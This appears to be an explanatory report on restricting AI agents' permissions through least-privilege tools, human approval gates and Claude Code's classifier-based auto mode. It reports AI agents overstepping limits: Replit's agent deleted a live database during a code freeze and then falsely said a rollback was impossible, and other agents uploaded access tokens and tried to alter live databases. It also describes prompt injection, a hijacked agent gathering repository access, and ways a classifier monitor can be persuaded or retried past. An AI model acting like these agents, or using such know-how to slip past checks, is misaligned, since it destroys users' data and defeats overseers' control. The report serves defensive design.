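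Models erred in opposite directions. Even with both kinds of information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of them but completed no more than 61% of authorised requests. Unless software outside the model enforces permissions, a company that swaps one model for another could therefore change its assistant's effective permissions without changing any settings.

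That software can easily check whether a user may take an action, because it can look up the answer in a list. It is harder to check whether an outsider's document prompted a tool call, because the system has to track which text influenced the model.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application on Replit. Replit lets people create and run software by describing it to a coding agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. About nine days into the project, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

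When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". The model produced this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but a rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent had a tool that could run database commands, its credential worked on the live database, and nothing checked the command before it ran. With a credential for a separate development copy, the same command would have destroyed only test data. A read-only credential for the live database would have enforced the freeze by blocking the command. A confirmation prompt might also have worked, if Lemkin had read it and understood what the command did.

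Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This is the change that addresses the cause. He also said that Replit was working on a chat-only mode for planning, and that the agent would now search Replit's documentation, which might have prevented the false claim about the rollback. Even with separate databases, changes eventually have to reach the live one, so that step still needs its own limit.

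### Narrowing one task

Suppose a small firm's assistant can access the firm's accounts, files, address book and mail, and a user types "email the March invoice to the client". The firm can restrict the assistant at several points, starting with the tools it provides.

An assistant emailing a client about an invoice needs tools to find the invoice, look up the client and send mail. It does not need tools to issue refunds, delete files or create mail filters. Many more tools are available, with Surapani and colleagues citing a count of 177,436 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol. Longer tool lists also lead to more excess calls. When Zhang and colleagues tested two models with less precise requests, increasing the number of related tools from 10 to 15 raised the number of calls per needed tool from 3.60 to 4.21, after which it levelled off. The host also has to reject calls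 to tools that are not on the list, because a model can still include the name of one in its output. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 96 of the 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues ran without extra guidance.

The host can then limit which tools work at each step. It might keep send_email locked until the assistant has found one invoice and one client, and lock it again after one message, so that an instruction hidden in a document could not cause a second email. But real tasks don't always follow the expected order. If there are two March invoices, the assistant may need to ask the user and search again, and a rigid sequence would prevent that.

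Even a single permitted email can carry the firm's accounts to a stranger, so the arguments of the call matter as much as the tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they control which tools exist but by default do not authorise each call. For the invoice, a check on each call might apply these rules:

| Part of the email | What the check allows |
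|---|---|
| Recipient | The billing address in the client's record |
| Copies | None |
| Attachment | The March invoice from the accounts, and nothing else |
| Text | Anything |

The source of the permitted value matters, because if the assistant takes the address from a recent email that says "please use our new billing address", the check will enforce whatever address the sender chose. Paths and amounts are easier to check than recipients. A file tool can reject anything outside the folder for March, and a program can compare the total on the invoice with the total in the accounts. The text of the outgoing email is the hardest to check, because no simple rule can distinguish a polite covering note from one that reveals another client's prices.

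The firm can reduce that danger by limiting what data comes back to the assistant. The search tool could return only the invoice number and a reference to the file, which the mail tool would then attach without the model reading it. The model then couldn't leak other clients' prices or follow an instruction hidden in the invoice, because it would have seen neither. The firm should also limit what the assistant sends to its tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a filter between the assistant and its tools that removes personal details a call does not need. Its test of 90 scenarios used scripted imitations of four models, so it can show that the filter works but not how often real assistants share too much.

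Finally, an assistant may hand part of the job to a sub-agent, a second model run with its own instructions. A sub-agent that only looks for the invoice should get only the search tool. At a minimum, it should never receive authority that its parent lacks. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents with a system called CapScope. Before the agent has seen any project files or tool output, the host uses a prediction of what the task needs to set a ceiling on authority for the whole task. When the agent delegates, it proposes a grant of authority for the sub-agent, and the ceiling limits that grant.

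Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful in combination when they are split between sub-agents, just as when they are split between connections. If one sub-agent can read the accounts and another can send mail, the accounts can leak when the parent agent passes text between them. A check on the whole task would therefore have to treat the sub-agents as one actor.

### How three systems choose the limits

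Writing such rules by hand for every email would be tedious. Three research systems, MiniScope, Progent and PRISM, choose the limits automatically. They differ in what they limit and in what causes them to block something they should allow.

MiniScope works on scopes. Siu and colleagues describe it as deriving the smallest set of OAuth-style scopes for a task and enforcing it. According to Xu, it works out which scopes contain which others, and then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose answers are whole numbers. In its simplest form, such a program sets *x*ₛ to 1 if it grants scope *s* and to 0 otherwise. It then minimises

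∑ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ

over all scopes, where *c*ₛ is the cost of a scope, on the condition that the granted scopes cover every operation in the plan.

The costs assigned to scopes can determine which ones the program picks. To search Gmail for the invoice and send it, the assistant could use either gmail.readonly with gmail.send or gmail.modify alone. If every scope has a cost of 1, the program picks gmail.modify, which also lets the assistant change drafts. If broader scopes have sufficiently higher costs, it picks the pair. Xu notes that MiniScope does not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

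This approach lets the mail service itself enforce the resulting scopes, but scopes are coarse, and no Gmail scope limits sending to a single client. Most wrong refusals would come from wrong plans. For example, if the invoice is in the file store instead of the mailbox, the assistant lacks the scope to fetch it and has to request another scope.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. It blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the assistant learns more. For the invoice, the first policy might allow email to any of the firm's clients. Once the assistant has found the right client, the model can propose allowing only that client's address.

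Before a policy change takes effect, a solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, compares the calls that the old and new policies allow. If the new policy allows nothing extra, Progent applies it automatically. If it only adds permissions, someone has to approve it, or the firm can have Progent refuse all such changes. A checker must also treat a change that removes one permission and adds another as an expansion, because otherwise authority could grow without approval.

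Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy changes needed approval. The researchers report that the assistants remained about as useful.

PRISM limits whole tools, and learns which ones a task needs by taking them away. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, run tasks in a sandbox, a test environment that they can reset after each attempt. They define how necessary a tool is for a task as

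P(success with the tool) − P(success without it),

with the other available tools held fixed. In one example, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut its success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no clear difference, although the assistant had used it in 31% of runs, because it could read copies of the logs elsewhere. A system that learned only from past use would have kept the command line.

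PRISM cannot try every combination of tools, so it makes 512 trial runs per benchmark and trains a model to predict the results of the rest. It then groups similar tasks into roles, 6.7 on average, and picks tools for each role that can complete its tasks while limiting what an attacker could reach. It assigns each new request a role based only on the request's text. When it can't determine which of two roles fits, it grants the tools they share and asks the user about the others, which happened in 6.8% of sessions.

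Luo and colleagues compared PRISM with Progent and with giving the assistant every tool:

| | All tools | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Tools available, on average | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| High-risk tools an attacker could reach | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Injection cases with a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

The drop in completed tasks is the best available estimate of the harm from wrong refusals. Progent completed 3.1 fewer tasks per hundred and PRISM 1.2 fewer, though the drop for PRISM could be due to chance. Both figures leave out refusals that the assistant worked around. PRISM also depends on new tasks resembling those it has tried, so an office whose work changes often would probably see more failures and questions.

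The comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent. Luo and colleagues wrote its policies themselves, using one template for each type of task, so the results may reflect those templates more than the policies a model would write for each request. All the models date from 2024, and all the tasks are simulated. The reach figure measures the share of tools an attacker can reach, not the harm the attacker can do with them. Access to send_email alone would count as a small share, but it may be enough to leak everything the assistant has read.

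For the invoice, PRISM would probably remove the tools for refunds and deletion but still let the assistant email anyone. Progent could limit those emails to a set recipient. Since PRISM acts before a session starts and Progent checks each tool call, a firm could use both.

### When a manipulated request asks for more

Each of these systems bases its limits on the task. One objection is that anyone who can influence the request can then widen the limits. For example, the client might write in the email that the invoice must come with the full account history, and the assistant might then ask for access to it.

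*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection against an earlier version of Progent, warning that hostile text in a tool's output could lead it to loosen its own policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently. An attacker may still fool the model that proposes the change, but the change needs approval. If the firm refuses all expansions, the attack fails, but so do legitimate tasks that turn out to need more permissions partway through. If a person decides, the defence depends on how carefully that person reviews each request. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an assistant from giving the user false information in its answer.

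CapScope avoids the problem during the task by setting its ceiling before the agent reads any outside text. This does not help if the hostile text is in the request itself, as when a user pastes in the client's email and writes "please deal with this". CapScope then predicts what the task needs from the client's words. PRISM has the same weakness when it assigns a role. In these cases, the remaining protection is a limit that no request can change.

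*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes combining such a limit with authority that can grow and shrink. An agent starts with a small baseline and may borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. A ceiling, based on a rule from Meta, stops any session from combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. Anything the agent reads counts toward this ceiling for the rest of the session, even after the agent gives up access, because the text is still in its context.

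The invoice task can easily break this rule. If the assistant searches the mailbox for the client's address, it reads text from strangers while also handling a private invoice and sending mail. If it instead takes the address from the firm's own records, and no outsider can write to those records, it reads no untrusted input and the task can go ahead.

Below the ceiling, borrowed authority has a price per minute:

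cost = *s* × ∑ *hw*.

Here *w* is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and *h* starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three dangerous properties and 3 when it has two. If sending mail counts as writing, holding access to the invoice and the mail tool uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. These units come from a budget that refills slowly, and when it runs out the agent loses everything it has borrowed. Sub-agents share their parent's budget and history, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a job among them.

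In a simulated example, a hijacked coding agent asks for access to one private code repository after another. It gets access to eight and holds it for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from publishing any of them. The owner sees one request for 22 repositories during a task that should have needed none, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

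Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers for illustration and have not tested the design with real agents. The design works only if every credential the agent can use comes from the system that keeps the budget, and if someone has correctly labelled the sensitive data and the tools that reach outside. They hoped that agents would plan more carefully if they could see how much of the budget each action would use. The later test with privilege labels only modestly supports this idea, because labels on their own mostly delayed the use of powerful tools.

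The objection is therefore partly right. A manipulated request can widen any limit that the system derives from it, but not one that someone else set beforehand. Narrow limits also don't stop attacks that need no extra authority. Most of the injection cases in which PRISM failed involved tasks that required permission to change something. In the invoice example, someone who gets a false billing address into the client's record will receive the invoice even though every check passes. A person who knows the client might notice the new address before the email goes out.

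## Asking a person before a sensitive action

A good confirmation gate holds an email until a person approves it and shows that person where it is going. Someone who knows the client can catch a false billing address only if the gate does both. Users see little more than a box with two buttons, but the protection depends on what the software does before and after they click "approve".

### From the rule to the receipt

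An approval gate starts with a rule that determines which actions must wait for a person's approval. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries advise that designers or operators set this rule and never leave it to the agent. An assistant that decides for itself when to ask may decide wrongly, and an injected instruction may persuade it not to ask.

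The action then has to pause for approval, which works only if every route to the action passes through the approval gate. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides with an unusually complete gate design, describes a common gap: a coding agent's permission prompts cover only the agent's own tool calls. If a scheduled program publishes grades by calling a university's course system directly, no prompt appears, and there may be nobody at the keyboard to answer one. The developer has to build the gate into that program.

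MCP servers can pause a call to ask the user for confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) defines two modes for this. In form mode, the host shows the user a form and returns the answer. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page, for sensitive exchanges that should not pass through the host's software. Form mode is more convenient, but it relies on the host to show the question properly and not answer it for the user.

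Next, the person needs to see exactly what will happen, which a request to "approve deployment" doesn't show. The lecture slides call the record of these details the intent. It covers the operation, its targets, values and timing, the content involved, and any conditions that must hold. In their example, before an agent publishes a make-up quiz, the intent lists the course, the quiz, the one student who may take it, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and the conditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished.

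For an email, the screen should show the full address of every recipient, including blind copies, along with the text and the attachments. The host should take these details from the call that will run, not from the assistant's summary, because a fault that affects the call can also affect the summary. An assistant that confuses one Ana with another will write "Reply to Ana about Thursday", which is what the user expects to read. An injected instruction that makes the assistant add a recipient can also make it omit that recipient from the summary. The same goes for a link or an upload, where "share the report with the team" could describe a private folder or a public website. The screen can include a summary to help the user follow a long message, but it should still show the full message.

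The person then approves or refuses. The gate has to verify who answered, so that an assistant can't approve its own request. If the person corrects the message instead, the corrected version is a new intent and needs its own approval.

Approval is only useful if the software then runs what the person approved. The slides do this with a digest, a short string computed from the whole intent. In practice, changing even one character of the intent produces a different digest. Let *x* be the intent that the person approved, *x*′ the one about to run, and *H* the function that computes the digest. The action runs only if

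*H*(*x*′) = *H*(*x*), the time is before the expiry, and the approval's one-time code is unused.

The program also rechecks that the listed conditions hold. In the slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes. The one-time code guards against duplicate emails, which the digest can't detect. If the network fails and the program retries, the second email is identical to the first, so its digest matches and the client could receive two invoices. Because the code works only once, the program has to find out what happened to the first email before it asks for another approval.

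If nobody answers, the action should not run. The slides' rule is "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission." The program should stop and leave a short report with the reason, the current state and a new intent ready for review. For emergencies, the slides suggest a separate route with stronger identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards. Refusing by default can mean missing a filing deadline while the request sits unread, so someone should be on call for actions that can't wait.

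Finally, the program keeps a receipt of who approved the action, which checks the program repeated and what changed. Someone can compare the receipt with the mailbox or the database. The assistant's own account is a poor substitute, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible.

### An email whose recipient changes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email an invoice to Ana, who works for a client called Birch. At 2:00 the screen shows the invoice, the email text and Ana's address at Birch, and at 2:03 the user approves. Ana has just changed jobs, and at 2:05 the address book at the user's firm replaces her Birch address with one at her new employer. The assistant sends the email at 2:06.

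| What the software does after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| Treats "email the invoice to Ana" as approved and looks up her address | The invoice goes to a company that should not have it |
| Sends the saved message to the address on the screen | The invoice goes to Birch, as approved, but perhaps to an unattended mailbox |
| Looks up the address again and compares it with the approved one | The software finds the change, stops and asks the user |

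In the first case, the user approved a goal and the software chose how to carry it out. Sending the saved copy is much safer because it can only go to an address the user saw. Sending it can still be wrong, since the user approved the message on the assumption that Ana worked at Birch, and only repeating the lookup would show if that had changed.

The digest helps only if it covers the right details. If the developer computes it from the name "Ana" and the text, it stays the same when the address changes, so the check still passes. An attachment needs a digest of its contents as well as its name, because someone could save a different file under the same name. A mailing list is harder, because its address stays the same while people join and leave. In the slides, the system therefore checks the individual recipients again when it sends the message. A firm can do this for its own lists, but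 it usually can't see who is on a client's list, or whether Ana's mailbox forwards everything to someone else.

Conditions can also change in the short gap between the last check and sending. The saved address protects against a change in the address book, but for conditions that change quickly, the service that performs the action would have to check the condition and act in a single step.

Strict matching also creates more requests. One exercise in the slides describes an agent about to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after approval. The old approval no longer matches, and reusing it would publish a grade that nobody reviewed. But if asked to read all 120 grades again, the teacher would probably approve them without reading carefully. A better screen would show the changed score next to the old one and ask the teacher to approve the new set. The digest should also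 leave out details that don't matter, such as when the program prepared the file, or harmless changes will keep cancelling approvals.

### Which actions to gate

A gate on every action would interrupt people constantly, so the designer has to sort the actions. The slides sort them by consequence, with a default for each level:

| Consequence | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opening a file or a log | Automatic, with a limited credential |
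| Reversible local change | Editing a private working copy | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
| Reversible shared change | Creating a draft that colleagues can see | Notify people |
| External effect | Sending an email, publishing grades | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive change | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies |

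Sorting by tool is simpler. A designer goes through the tool list once and marks send_message as needing approval and search_messages as not needing it. Servers can help by labelling their tools. Google documents a readOnlyHint label, which is true for a tool that changes nothing. It is false by default, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that might change something. A host can use these labels to decide when to ask for approval, but most hosts treat them as untrusted, since a malicious server could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

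Iyer and Babu found in the case of calendar updates that one tool can produce several kinds of consequence. If the designer requires approval for every use of the calendar tool, users have to approve each change to a private reminder, but without that requirement the assistant can move a meeting with forty guests without asking.

To sort by consequence, the software has to check each call's details and the current state of what it would affect, such as whether an event has other guests, whether a recipient is outside the company, or whether the service keeps old versions of a file. This produces fewer prompts, but the software can get it wrong, for instance by treating a contractor's company address as internal. When it can't determine the consequence, it should prompt the user. The two methods work well together. Read-only tools can usually run without a prompt, tools that always send something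 outside can always require one, and the software needs to examine the details only for the remaining tools.

Reading can also need a person's approval, because a tool that only fetches web pages can still leak private mail. The security agencies therefore include network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) among the actions that may need a checkpoint.

Consequences for other people are easy to miss. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list. The removal accomplished the user's task, but the user had not explicitly approved it and the agent could not reverse it. Under a rule based on tools, the removal might well count as a routine booking change. A rule based on consequences would catch it only if the designer had considered whom an action affects, as well as whether the user can undo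 it.

### What OWASP and the security agencies recommend

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers assistants that can do damage when their output is mistaken or manipulated. It gives three root causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Asking a person to confirm an action addresses the third.

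OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen. The approval step can sit in the outside service or in the extension, OWASP's word for the code that provides a tool. For an assistant that writes and publishes social media posts, OWASP would put the step inside the function that posts. Like Google's approval step for Gmail, this step works even if a host fails to show a prompt, but it doesn't cover programs that call the service directly. OWASP also recommends that outside services check every request against their security policies rather than rely on the model to decide what it may do.

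In OWASP's main example, which resembles Iyer and Babu's, an assistant only has to summarise email but can also send it. OWASP offers three remedies, which developers can combine: using an extension that can only read, using a read-only credential, or having the user review every draft and press send. The first two are better for this assistant because they require no attention from the user. Manual review makes more sense for an assistant whose job includes writing replies. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, which reduce the damage but do not prevent it.

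Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks. OWASP (2026) says the list draws on thousands of real security incidents. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises Android developers to require human approval for all high-impact operations.

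On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that a person approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent carries it out. They also advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to state clearly who is responsible when something goes wrong.

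One recommendation is to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which makes sense because the logs may be the only record of what the agent did. Another is for organisations to test regularly whether an agent can get around its human approval steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a person as well for those with high stakes.

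They also warn against relying on old permissions. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks its authority only when it starts. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a new check for every request. Human approvals that never expire carry the same risk.

The agencies' general advice is stricter than any of this. They say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would leave few actions that need approval. Many organisations already let agents do more than that, so the agencies' advice on approvals will probably matter more in practice. Both that advice and OWASP's cover when to ask a person, but they omit the important question of how to keep that person reading the requests.

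### Google's confirmation prompts

Google's MCP servers for Workspace show a confirmation form before an assistant sends email, modifies a shared calendar event, updates or trashes a file, or accesses shared data. Google thus decides when to ask partly by an action's consequences, since changing a shared event triggers the form. It also requires confirmation for some reading, which many designs allow without asking.

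The separate address for hosts that cannot show forms leaves out some tools and some results. An individual call may still need approval, depending on the organisation's policy and what the call affects. The contacts and Google Classroom servers don't use these forms.

The gate also covers domain-wide delegation, in which an administrator lets a program act as any user in the organisation. Such a program does not have to register as an AI agent, but Google still returns confirmation forms for its sensitive calls. This stops programs with very broad access from bypassing the gate, but only for calls that go through the MCP servers.

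An approval cannot override an administrator's block. If a company forbids its assistants to email outsiders, such an email stays blocked even if an employee clicks "approve". This is sensible, because an employee who is in a hurry or has been deceived by an attacker should not be able to lift a limit that the company set in advance.

A badly made host could still shorten the recipient list on a form or submit the form by itself, so Google's advice to connect only trusted applications matters. Many hosts also show their own prompts, so the user might have to approve the same email twice. Google lets developers adjust the host's general prompts to reduce duplicates while keeping its other permission rules active. This is probably wise, because people who are asked the same question twice mostly learn to click faster.

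### How well people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. These prompts are typically requests to run a particular command, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds a day.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97%. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, someone has to insert a dangerous command and see whether they reject it.

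Anthropic studied whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

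Of the 1,053 testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, and the rest approved it. The margin of error is about two percentage points, which doesn't change the conclusion. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is likely the main explanation. Some of the decline might also occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts in a given time, so they may make up a larger share of those who reach 50.

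The study's limits could have skewed its results in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether someone who misses one danger would catch the next, or whether people improve after a mistake. It tested computer commands, which even experienced programmers can find hard to read at a glance, so the results may not apply to emails or calendar events. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the gap is too large for that to explain easily.

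Users' settings suggest that many had already given up on the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell can. About 62% had either told the agent not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

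In the terms of the lecture slides, "don't ask again" is an approval with no expiry that covers a whole class of actions. A user who clicks it while the agent is running harmless tests also approves any command in that class that the agent runs next month. People understandably choose it because a gate that interrupts them a hundred times a day over harmless commands is hardly worth having. But a dangerous command in that class will then also run without anyone seeing it.

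### Fewer and clearer requests

Gates can be useful even though they interrupt people's work and miss most of the danger. The same users who reject 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting a task. Plans come up less often than commands, they are in ordinary language, and users usually have an opinion about how they want the work done.

This is good evidence that people read plans, but weaker evidence that they catch dangers in them, since a user might reject a plan because it is too complicated or uses the wrong library. Nobody planted a dangerous step in those plans, so there is no figure to compare with the 13.6%. Plans also leave out details. Someone who approves "clean up the old test records" has not seen the deletion command, which might delete more than those records. So for serious actions, approving a plan can't replace approving the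 exact action.

Older research on web browsers suggests that people respond to some warnings and ignore others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome covering more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. When warned that a site's connection might not be secure, they continued a third of the time in Firefox and 70.2% of the time in Chrome. This large difference suggests that the design of a warning matters, though the two browsers' users may also have differed. The findings may not fully apply to AI assistants, because leaving a suspicious website is easy, while refusing an assistant's command can hold up a person's own work.

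Reducing the number of prompts would probably help, but it would not be enough. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could set in, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Adding a second reviewer wouldn't solve this either. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%.

In practice the figure could be lower, since each person might assume the other had read the request carefully. A two-person rule for deleting data is worth having only if both people have time to read the request and can understand it.

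Asking about things the person can judge seems most likely to help. A user may not know what a long shell command does, but usually knows whether Ana should see the March invoice. Suppose an assistant handles 60 steps in a day, of which 45 are reading, ten are changes to drafts, four are messages to colleagues and one is an email to a client. Asking before every step except reading would produce 15 requests, asking before every message would produce five, and asking only before external messages would produce one. The firm may accept some risk from unapproved internal messages so that people actually read the request about the client.

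The screen can also highlight anything unusual. For an email, it could highlight an address the firm has never written to, or a file it has never sent outside the company. For the 120 grades, it could list the scores that changed most since the last version. Ordinary software should choose what to highlight by comparing the exact action with past records, because an assistant that has made an error may not flag it.

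Standing approvals can be narrower than "don't ask again". For example, a host could offer to allow messages to one address until the end of the day. The user would see fewer prompts, and a message to anyone else would still need approval.

These changes are reasonable guesses based on how people treat plans and browser warnings. They need the same kind of test that Anthropic gave its permission prompts. For example, a firm could occasionally show office workers an email with the wrong recipient and record how many stop it. Until then, a firm should not assume that a clear prompt will catch most errors, and it should still remove the tools and permissions that the assistant does not need. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

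## Letting a second model approve or block actions

The automated check that blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's study is a second language model that reads a proposed action and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic calls this auto mode. It appeared in the coding agent Claude Code in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Auto mode changes who approves actions but not which tools and credentials the agent has, so an action that the second model wrongly allows runs with the agent's full authority.

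### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", some of which are on the developer's laptop and others on a server that colleagues share. The agent reads some files, edits one, and then issues a command that deletes a batch of branches on the server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) adapts this example from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In the same log, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

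According to Anthropic's *auto mode config*, fixed rules that forbid an action or always require asking apply before the second model checks it. Rules that allow an action also carry over, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, including the common rules that allow any Python program. Those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

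The agent's file reads then pass without review, because reading and searching are on a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything. Its edit also passes, because auto mode exempts changes to files inside the project. The reasoning is that the developer can inspect and undo these changes using version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

Everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier. That covers shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first stage, it answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run at once. The deletion command probably would not, and would go to the second stage, where the model gets the same input except for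 one instruction, which now tells it to reason carefully before deciding. The system can therefore reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

The second stage compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. In that last comparison, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This developer asked the agent to tidy up and may have meant only the branches on the laptop. The deletion is hard to reverse and affects other people, so the classifier should block it.

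In August, Anthropic described "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode strips out the agent's explanations and tool results.

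The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations because they might persuade it. An agent trying to delete a branch may write that the branch is "definitely agent-owned", or that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier, and a classifier that reads this may accept it. The classifier doesn't see tool results either, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. If a line planted in a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier sees the attempt to send them but not the line, and can reject the attempt without knowing what caused it.

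In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

With this design, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback to make the classifier more resistant to injection. The company has since restored some of the missing context in a controlled form. By August the classifier also received facts such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would throw away unsaved work.

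Stripping tool results protects the classifier but not the agent, so a separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take over the agent. Within a sub-agent, the parent agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so anything the parent requested would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the parent hands it over. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the results.

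### After a block

The session normally continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. In the branch example, the agent might list the branches it proposes to delete and ask the developer to confirm, or delete only those on the laptop.

After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the person. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

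This makes wrong refusals cheap, because a harmless command that the classifier blocks usually costs one more attempt. It also gives a determined agent more than one chance. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, which is the miss rate Anthropic measured on real cases, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

Real attempts are not independent, and most agents will not keep trying after a refusal, so this is more of a worst case than a forecast. It still shows why the limit on consecutive refusals matters.

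### False blocks and misses

For its March figures on the second stage's gains and losses, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

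What these rates mean in daily use depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both stages, the expected numbers are

false blocks = 9,980 × 0.004 ≈ 40

misses = 20 × 0.17 = 3.4.

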